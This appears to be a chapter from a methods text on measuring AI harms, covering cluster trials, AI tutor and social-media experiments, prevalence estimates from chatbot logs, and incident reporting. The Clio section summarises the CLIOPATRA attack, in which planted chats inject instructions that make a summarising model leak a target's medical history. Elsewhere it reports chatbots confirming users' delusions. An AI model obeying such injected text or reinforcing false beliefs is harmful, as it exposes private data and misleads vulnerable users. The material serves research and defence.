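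Suppose that each pupil's result has variance σ². The total for a class of m pupils then has variance mσ² from the pupils individually, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because their results move together. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the class average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of participants by it gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. With classes of 20 and ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 208 independent pupils.

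Adding classes therefore helps more than adding pupils to each class. Doubling the number of classes from 50 to 100 would raise the effective number from 208 to 417. Doubling the size of each class to 40 would raise it only to 227, although both trials would have 2,000 pupils. A class of any size adds no more to the effective number than 1/ρ independent pupils would, or five in this case.

Randomizing large groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a group, is small. In regions of 10,000 people with a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is about 101, so each region provides about as much information as 99 independent people.

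Researchers sometimes randomise groups but analyse the people in them as if they were independent. With a design effect of 4.8, their margins of error would be less than half as wide as they should be. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 37% of the time. A reviewer should check that the analysis accounts for the grouping, usually by clustering the standard errors by the unit that the researchers randomised.

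### AI tutors in school classes

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did cluster their errors in this way in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023 they tested two maths tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then sat an exam on very similar ones without books or laptops.

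Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes used GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer. The comparison classes had their textbooks and notes. The table gives scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
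|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

Exam scores fell by 5.4 points with GPT Base (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10), so it is clearer that scores fell than by how much.

The most likely explanation is that pupils copied answers from GPT Base. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but pupils did no worse on the exam problems that matched the practice problems where it made more logical errors. If they had been learning faulty methods from it, they should have done worse on those exam problems. A more accurate model would therefore not necessarily fix the problem, since pupils can copy correct answers just as easily.

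Pupils with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. A satisfaction survey would therefore have misled the school about both products. The exam came straight after practice, so the study does not show whether the loss lasted.

Other trials have found that AI helps. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomised access to AI among individual undergraduates learning a new topic. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain persisted a week later.

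Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, run with Fab AI. The researchers randomised 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils, either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The interval would have been less than half as wide if the scores of the 1,423 pupils tested both before and after had been independent of one another.

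Google randomised classes within each school because this gives more statistical power than randomising whole schools. It also increases the risk of spillover, especially as many teachers taught both kinds of class. Observers in every school watched for spillover and recorded only two incidents, in which a pupil from a comparison class sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. If teachers carried ideas from Gemini classes into comparison classes without observers noticing, the true benefit would be larger than the trial found. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

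These results can all be right, because the pupils used AI under different conditions. The Turkish pupils with GPT Base worked alone and could ask it for the answer, whereas teachers in Sierra Leone planned each lesson, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Google also found that pupils who started with stronger maths gained more, so a school's average could rise while the gap between its stronger and weaker pupils widened.

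### When each result is better but the collection is worse

Some harms do not appear in any one person's results. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. The researchers randomly assigned them no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI.

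Writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was). The gains were largest for writers who had done poorly on a short creativity test and almost zero for the most creative writers.

The researchers then used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase from one idea was about a tenth of that range.

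The researchers detected this loss of variety by comparing the whole set of stories, which readers scoring one story at a time could not have done. An assessor could make similar comparisons across job applications, research proposals or news articles. But the experiment supplied every idea from a single model, and the writers never saw each other's work. People using several models might produce more varied stories, while writers who copy whatever sells might produce even less varied ones. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* quotes the researchers' concern that writers rewarded for using AI will use it more, reducing variety further.

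### Paying people to leave a platform

When most people already use a product, researchers can pay some of them to stop. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups would experience quitting and find the surveys similar.

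People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone in the middle of the group up by a little over two percentiles. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, but it did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French election, pooled its results with earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.05 from leaving Facebook.

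Phone records showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The study therefore mostly compared using each platform with using other apps, and it provides little evidence about whether social media as a whole makes people unhappy. Allcott and colleagues also tried standard non-experimental methods on their own data and got answers that were biased in unpredictable directions, which is a good reason to run such experiments despite the cost.

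The same team's *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving the platforms had little or no effect on political views but reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook also reduced knowledge of general news.

These experiments measure what happens when one person leaves a platform and almost everyone else stays. The longer Facebook offer went to about 5,400 people scattered across the United States. Their friends still arranged events on Facebook, and politicians and newspapers still wrote for its users. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people left at once.

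Quitting an app could make one teenager worse off even if everyone would benefit from quitting together. Suppose a teenager who quits gains one point of well-being from sleeping better but loses three from missing the invitations that classmates send there. A teenager who quits alone ends up two points worse off. If the whole class quit, the invitations would go out some other way and everyone would gain one point. Researchers who paid scattered individuals to quit would therefore conclude that the app was good for teenagers. Paying whole schools to quit would give a better estimate of the effect on friendships, but it still could not show what would happen to newspapers or elections in a country without the platform.

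### Changing what a platform shows

Another approach leaves people on the platform and changes what they see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

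After a week, participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points higher than their comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 points lower (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate these shifts to three years or slightly more of the recent trend in American attitudes. The last survey came only a day after the experiment ended, so this comparison does not show that the effect lasts.

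Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the feed that X had deployed. For about seven weeks in summer 2023, they paid 4,965 US users to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This let them measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and turning it off for those who had been using the algorithmic one.

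Turning the algorithm on made users' opinions more conservative. Users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning it off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

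The accounts people follow may explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. Other participants who switched the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to control what they see.

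Older studies that found little effect from removing a feature do not show that introducing it had little effect. For example, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 election and found no measurable change in eight political attitudes. Those posts could still have affected attitudes when the feature was introduced. An assessor who wants to know how introducing a feature affects people should study new users or, better, randomise before the launch.

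The two X experiments also got different results on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and changed this hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds that differed in many ways and found no change. A regulator asking what X's algorithm does should give more weight to the comparison of whole feeds, and a designer looking for a remedy should start with the experiment on hostile posts.

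Neither experiment could measure how a feed changes what people write. If an algorithm rewards outrage, politicians and activists will presumably post more of it, and those posts also reach people whose own feeds are chronological. Both groups in each experiment then see angrier posts, so the difference between the groups doesn't include this effect.

### Experimenting on the public without consent

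Participants in both X studies agreed to take part, but companies routinely test changes on users without their knowledge. The best-known case is a Facebook experiment reported in a 2014 paper by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of hundreds of thousands of users for a week to see whether the mood of the users' own posts would change. It changed very slightly. Facebook relied on users' acceptance of its general terms instead of asking for their consent to the experiment, and after a public outcry the journal published an expression of concern.

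Defenders of such tests reply that Facebook could have made the same change to everyone's feed without asking anyone. A company that releases a chatbot to 100 million people also exposes them to unknown effects, and without a comparison group it may never learn what those effects are. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes generative AI as an experiment on society, with "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms". But Taylor concludes that regulators should scrutinise releases more closely, not that hidden tests are acceptable.

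The defenders' reply is convincing when a company would otherwise launch a change for everyone at once. Launching it first to a randomly chosen half of users exposes fewer people to any harm and makes the harm easier to detect. The reply is much weaker when researchers make a product worse than anyone planned to release, as Facebook did by removing cheerful posts. Users gain nothing from such a change, so researchers should get their consent first.

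Researchers can ask people for consent without spoiling the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose, and 74% later said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But volunteers may differ from other users. Gauthier and colleagues' survey company contacted 13,265 people, of whom 8,363 consented and 4,965 finished.

Consent is harder to obtain when researchers randomise groups. A patient can refuse to talk to the health service's chatbot but cannot opt out of a longer wait in the emergency department. In the jobs example, the applicants who lost out to users of the model might never have heard of the trial. Researchers can ask an independent ethics committee to weigh these risks, get permission from a body that answers to the people affected, and announce the trial in advance. In Sierra Leone, Google obtained approval from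 a national ethics committee and the education ministry, consent from parents and teachers, and agreement from the pupils. Researchers should also count harm to people outside the trial when deciding whether to stop it early.

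## Estimating how common harm is from usage records

An experiment can estimate how much a system changes people's risk of harm, but not how many of its users are in a situation where that risk matters. Chatbot developers can estimate that number from their records of what users write. They express it as a prevalence, the share of users or conversations that show a given condition in a given period. A developer could use it to decide which risks to study in an experiment, or how many counsellors a crisis service would need.

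### From conversations to a percentage

Suppose a developer wants to know how many users show signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, in a given week. Its analysts first have to define what counts as a sign. A novelist may be writing dialogue for a deluded character, and a worried sister may be describing her brother's symptoms. The estimate will be higher if the analysts count these cases.

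The definition used to classify conversations can greatly change the estimate. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It labelled 0.21% as mental health conversations when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. When any mental health content counted, the figure was 4.90%, or 23 times as high.

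To estimate a rate per conversation, analysts then draw a random sample from all conversations. If they want a rate per user, they should sample users and examine everything each one wrote that week, because heavy users account for more of the conversations. Conversations that people chose to publish or rate are easier to obtain, but those people may differ from other users.

A language model usually classifies the conversations, because people couldn't read millions of them. People then label a subsample by hand without seeing the model's answers. In McBain's study, two reviewers labelled 370 conversations and a third settled the 22 disagreements. The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the conversations, but much of that agreement could have come from chance, because most of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health. Kappa, a measure that discounts agreement expected by chance and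 equals 1 when reviewers always agree, was 0.65.

Comparing the two sets of labels gives the classifier's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). Analysts use both rates to correct the flagged share, then report an interval around the corrected share.

Analysts should report rates both per user and per conversation, and measure the classifier's errors separately for each. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 has a specificity of 99.9% per conversation. But someone who has 20 harmless conversations in a week has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, so the specificity for such users is 98%. Rates also depend on the period measured. If 0.07% of users show a condition each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show it every week, to 3.6%, if different people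 show it each week.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Suppose that 0.07% of the developer's million users show signs of psychosis, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of psychosis | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Other users | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

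Only 6% of the flagged users are true cases, and the flagged share of 1.06% is 15 times the true prevalence.

To correct it, analysts start from the fact that the flagged share combines true and false flags. If θ is the true prevalence, then

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the statisticians who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way for language models that grade text:

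θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the developer, this is

θ = (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000623 / 0.89 = 0.0007

or 0.07%, the true value.

The correction works this well only because the analysts know the specificity exactly. The table shows what happens if they believe it is 99% and are slightly wrong.

| True specificity | Users flagged | Estimated prevalence |
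|---|---|---|
| 98.95% | 11,123 | 0.126% |
| 99% | 10,623 | 0.070% |
| 99.05% | 10,123 | 0.014% |
| 99.07% | 9,923 | Below zero |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity can reduce the estimate to a fifth of the true value or nearly double it. To measure specificity even that precisely, analysts would have to manually check about 150,000 users who don't have the condition.

The usual confidence interval does not reflect this problem if it allows only for the random choice of conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to comments by reviewers of scientific papers. It recalculated the estimate 10,000 times, redrawing the sensitivity, specificity and data each time, so that the interval included uncertainty about the classifier. Even intervals that allow for classifier error can be too narrow when a condition is rare. In simulations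 for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), with a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, some 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time.

McBain's classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health. It flagged 4.90% under the broad definition. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate just below zero, although the published confidence interval is 4.84% to 4.95%. Some of the conversations were certainly about mental health, but 370 hand-checked conversations are too few to establish how many. The uncertainty in the specificity alone means the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. The published accuracy figures also imply that the classifier flagged roughly 14% of the hand-checked sample, which may therefore not have been typical of the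 collection.

For rare conditions, checking the flagged cases directly is much more efficient and doesn't require knowing the specificity. If the developer's analysts read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users chosen at random, they would find about 59 true cases. Multiplying that share by the 10,623 flagged users, then dividing by the sensitivity and the total number of users, gives a prevalence of 0.07%, with an interval of about 0.05% to 0.09%.

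Analysts still need the classifier's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, which is hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among nearly a million other users. About one unflagged user in 14,000 is a true case, so reading a few thousand at random would probably reveal none. Analysts can lower the classifier's threshold and read the borderline conversations, or check whether it flags cases that came to light in another way, such as through complaints. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that caught only about a fifth of problem patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and analysts cannot recover the true rate by correcting a count of zero.

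Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. When analysts use the same classifier in two periods and subtract one corrected estimate from the other, the specificity in the top line of the formula cancels out:

change in prevalence = change in flagged share / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the prevalence doubled to 0.14%, the number of flagged users would rise from 10,623 to 11,246, and the formula would give the right increase even if the analysts had the specificity slightly wrong. This holds only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If a popular horror series led 500 more users to write stories about hearing voices, and the classifier flagged them, the prevalence would appear to rise by 0.056 percentage points.

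### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Condition | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
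| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent large numbers of people. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rates still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

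OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It explained that small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low rates, and that a classifier must produce some false alarms to catch a useful share of true cases.

OpenAI gave no uncertainty intervals for the rates, and no sensitivity or specificity for the system that produced them. Without those, an outsider cannot tell whether 0.07% is a corrected estimate or the raw rate of flags. The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so their agreement doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified users in distress. The figures are good evidence that many people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT, but not of exactly how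 many.

OpenAI's later publications have not settled the matter. The February update described new tests based on simulated conversations but gave no new rates. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, presents a benchmark for the quality of replies and reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. In October the company released its first report on teenagers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. These figures do not show how many teenagers are in distress.

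OpenAI has warned that any new prevalence figures it publishes may not be comparable with the old ones because its tools keep changing. It could solve this by running the old and new classifiers on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

### How Clio analyses conversations without showing them to staff

Hand-checking means that somebody reads private conversations, which may contain a diagnosis or an account of abuse. Anthropic's Clio lets staff study how people use its Claude models without reading the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

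1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

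Analysts see only the descriptions and statistics for each group. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's output for 5,000 conversations, they found no group descriptions containing private information. They also ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Grouping conversations this way can reveal problems that nobody thought to define in advance and that a classifier built for one condition would miss.

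Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, and outside researchers have found a way around it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker opens accounts and plants chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The planted chats also contain instructions that make the summarising model reveal the target's details. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

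Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, reported that the third party that audited the tool's privacy in 2026 could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditor did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that this risk grows as Anthropic lets outside researchers use the tool and publishes the tool's summaries. An organisation that uses such a tool should therefore restrict who sees summaries of sensitive conversations, even after an auditor finds no leak.

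### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for disempowerment, a subtler harm than a mental health crisis. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their judgments or actions do not fit their own values. A chatbot might contribute by confirming a user's suspicion that their neighbours are spying on them, declaring a partner toxic, or writing every message that someone sends to a date.

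A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. It separately counted actualised disempowerment, where the conversation contained signs that this had happened, such as a user describing how they confronted a supposed conspirator or regretting that they sent a message the chatbot wrote.

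The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on several scales.

Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. The study found actualised distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential of any type was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in less than 1% of those about software development.

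The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they reflect only sampling error, not errors in the models' ratings. To test the larger model, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to check ratings of such rare conditions. If the model wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations as showing severe distortion of reality, that would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half of the 1,140. The first model makes errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

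Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because users may never notice the harm or return to report it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but wrongly flagged conversations could still outnumber them. The researchers also caution against treating the rates as precise. The study supports a rough claim that severe cases occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and its descriptions of those cases are probably more useful than its exact rates.

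The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because people who have been misled do not know it. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A developer that used satisfaction scores to monitor harm would therefore miss many of these cases, and training models on those scores might make the problem worse.

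In these rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising most sharply around June. Two new Claude models were released at roughly that time, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to them or to any other single cause. The overall rise was gradual, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common, but this does not explain the whole rise, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

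Better models could have produced the increase by giving users less to complain about. Of 1,000 rated conversations, for example, 400 might be complaints about faulty answers and 40 might show disempowerment potential. If an improved model prevented 300 of the complaints, the same 40 conversations would make up 5.7% of the total instead of 4%. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. To follow a trend reliably, a developer would have to draw a random sample of all conversations every month and classify it before deleting the text.

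### Scoring models in simulated conversations

Usage records from one company cannot show which company's model behaves best, because different models attract different users. A benchmark can compare models by giving them all the same situations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models on 809 measures of behaviour, such as whether a model guides a student towards a solution. One language model judged the 48,540 simulated conversations, and experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

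The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. They did worst on supporting learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points for being helpful.

The benchmark gives each model the same number of conversations for every measure, however rarely the situation arises in practice, so the failure rate of 46.9% does not show that nearly half of real conversations go badly. An assessor can estimate how many users receive bad replies by combining usage records with simulations. If 0.07% of a million weekly users show signs of psychosis and a model replies badly to 10% of such users in realistic simulations, about 70 users a week would receive a bad reply. This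 estimate assumes that simulated users behave like real ones, and it counts users who receive a bad reply, whether or not they are harmed.

### Why prevalence does not show cause

None of these figures shows that a chatbot harmed anybody, because people who are already in distress may be more likely to use one. Suppose that 0.1% of adults are in crisis in a given week, and that 60% of those in crisis use a chatbot, compared with 40% of other adults. Then about 0.15% of chatbot users would be in crisis, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The rate would still be above 0.1% if chatbots had helped a few of the users in crisis recover.

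Usage records can also hide harm. People who go into hospital, die, or give up the chatbot after a bad experience stop sending messages and disappear from the next week's figures. A chatbot that drove away its most troubled users could therefore have a lower recorded prevalence of distress among its users than one that helped them and kept them.

The same difficulty affects claims that a safeguard works. According to OpenAI's report on teenagers, users paused or ended nearly half of the conversations within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. 凤凰网 reports that the company presents this as a sign that its measures work. But some of those users would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by showing the reminder in a randomly chosen half of eligible conversations.

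A transcript also does not record what the user does after they stop typing, such as whether they sleep, call a friend or stop taking medication. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, add that clinicians cannot reliably judge someone's mental state from text alone. Two people may write similar things in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. People can also deteriorate over days or weeks of compulsive use without the chatbot ever writing anything obviously unsafe. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not have seen a decline that developed across many conversations.

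Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians collect short reports of episodes to which they suspect a chatbot contributed, and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, self-harm and changes in medication. They could then see whether patterns such as a chatbot repeatedly confirming a delusion tend to come before a crisis. The proposal includes privacy safeguards such as storing names separately and restricting access.

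Linked transcripts would supply the missing outcomes, but people who seek out a chatbot may still differ from those who don't. If clinicians invited only patients whose illness they already blamed on a chatbot, nearly every donated transcript would seem to confirm the suspicion. They could instead invite everyone admitted with a first episode of psychosis, along with similar people who are not ill, much as the Vioxx study matched heart patients with others. Researchers would then compare the two groups' chatbot use in the months before the first symptoms, since later use could be a result of the illness.

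## Collecting and interpreting reports of harm

Usage records end when a person closes the chat. The user, a relative or a doctor may know what happened next, and a reporting system lets them report it. As with RotaShield, reports can draw attention to a harm before anyone has measured it. They are much less useful for working out how common the harm is or whether it is growing.

### How to build a reporting system

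*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of organisation that could collect reports of harm from an AI system. A developer can check its logs and repair the model, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outside body, such as a charity, can apply public pressure, but it has little information beyond the reports and may close when its funding runs out. An organisation that uses the product, such as a health service that has launched an advice chatbot, cannot retrain the model, but it can change how staff use it or complain to the supplier.

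The service should accept reports from callers, their relatives and hospital staff. A caller whose appendix ruptured may be too ill to fill in a form, and a patient who waited longer in the emergency department may not know that the chatbot exists.

The form needs to define an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, calls an event an incident if an AI system's development or use leads to actual harm, and a hazard if it could have led to harm. If the chatbot tells a caller with appendicitis to stay at home but the caller goes to hospital anyway, that is a hazard. The service should collect reports of both but count them separately. It should define an incident by what happened to the person, not by whether the software malfunctioned, because the algorithm that passed over sicker Black patients was working as specified.

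| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and settings | To see whether problems began with an update |
| Date of the event and date of the report | To allow for late reports |
| The conversation, if the person consents | To check what the system wrote |
| What happened to the person, and how severe it was | To separate harm from annoyance |
| Who is reporting, and how they know | To find duplicates and ask follow-up questions |
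| Age, sex, language and region | To see whether one group is worse affected |
| Illnesses, medicines and other possible causes | To judge whether the system contributed |

Few people who report harm will know which version of a model they used, so a reporting button inside the chatbot should record the version automatically. The form should also have room to describe problems that developed over weeks.

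Several people may report the same event. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 565 news reports about self-driving vehicles that described only 75 incidents. Staff can find likely duplicates by matching the system, place and date. They should link these reports instead of deleting them, because one may include details that another leaves out. Two people who each received the same bad advice are separate cases, even if their reports look alike.

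Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines for mandatory reports that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Someone who did not buy or build the chatbot should then investigate. The investigator should first preserve the logs and the model version, before an update makes it impossible to repeat the conversation, and then search for other callers who received similar advice.

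Staff can easily neglect that search if they treat each report as a complaint to settle. Dai and colleagues give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. At VAERS, by contrast, staff look for reactions that appear unusually often across all reports.

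### Why counts mislead

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot had 10 million user-months last year (one user-month is one person using it for one month), and its developer received 20 reports of serious harm. This year the developer receives 40. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

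| | User-months | Harms per million | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Use quadruples and the rate halves | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| The rate doubles | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Reporting doubles after a news story | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

To tell the first explanation from the other two, the developer needs to divide the number of reports by the amount of use, called the exposure denominator. If use quadruples and reports double, the reported rate halves. But the number of people harmed still doubles, so a hospital planning its staffing should look at the total, while someone deciding whether to use the product should look at the rate. No denominator can distinguish the last two explanations, because both are consistent with the same numbers of reports and uses. For that,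 the developer needs a source that doesn't depend on people choosing to report, such as hospital records.

Late reports also make recent months look safer than they were. The self-driving incidents in Abraham and colleagues' data took an average of 170 days to appear. If 60% of a month's incidents are usually reported within three months, and 12 have been reported by that point, analysts can estimate the final total as 12/0.6, or 20. This correction, called nowcasting, fails if a scandal suddenly makes people report faster.

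### Checking news reports against California's collision records

Most public collections of AI incidents rely on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and the OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a collection against mandatory reports. Companies that test these cars on California's roads must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles about collisions within ten days and report their mileage every year, or face penalties.

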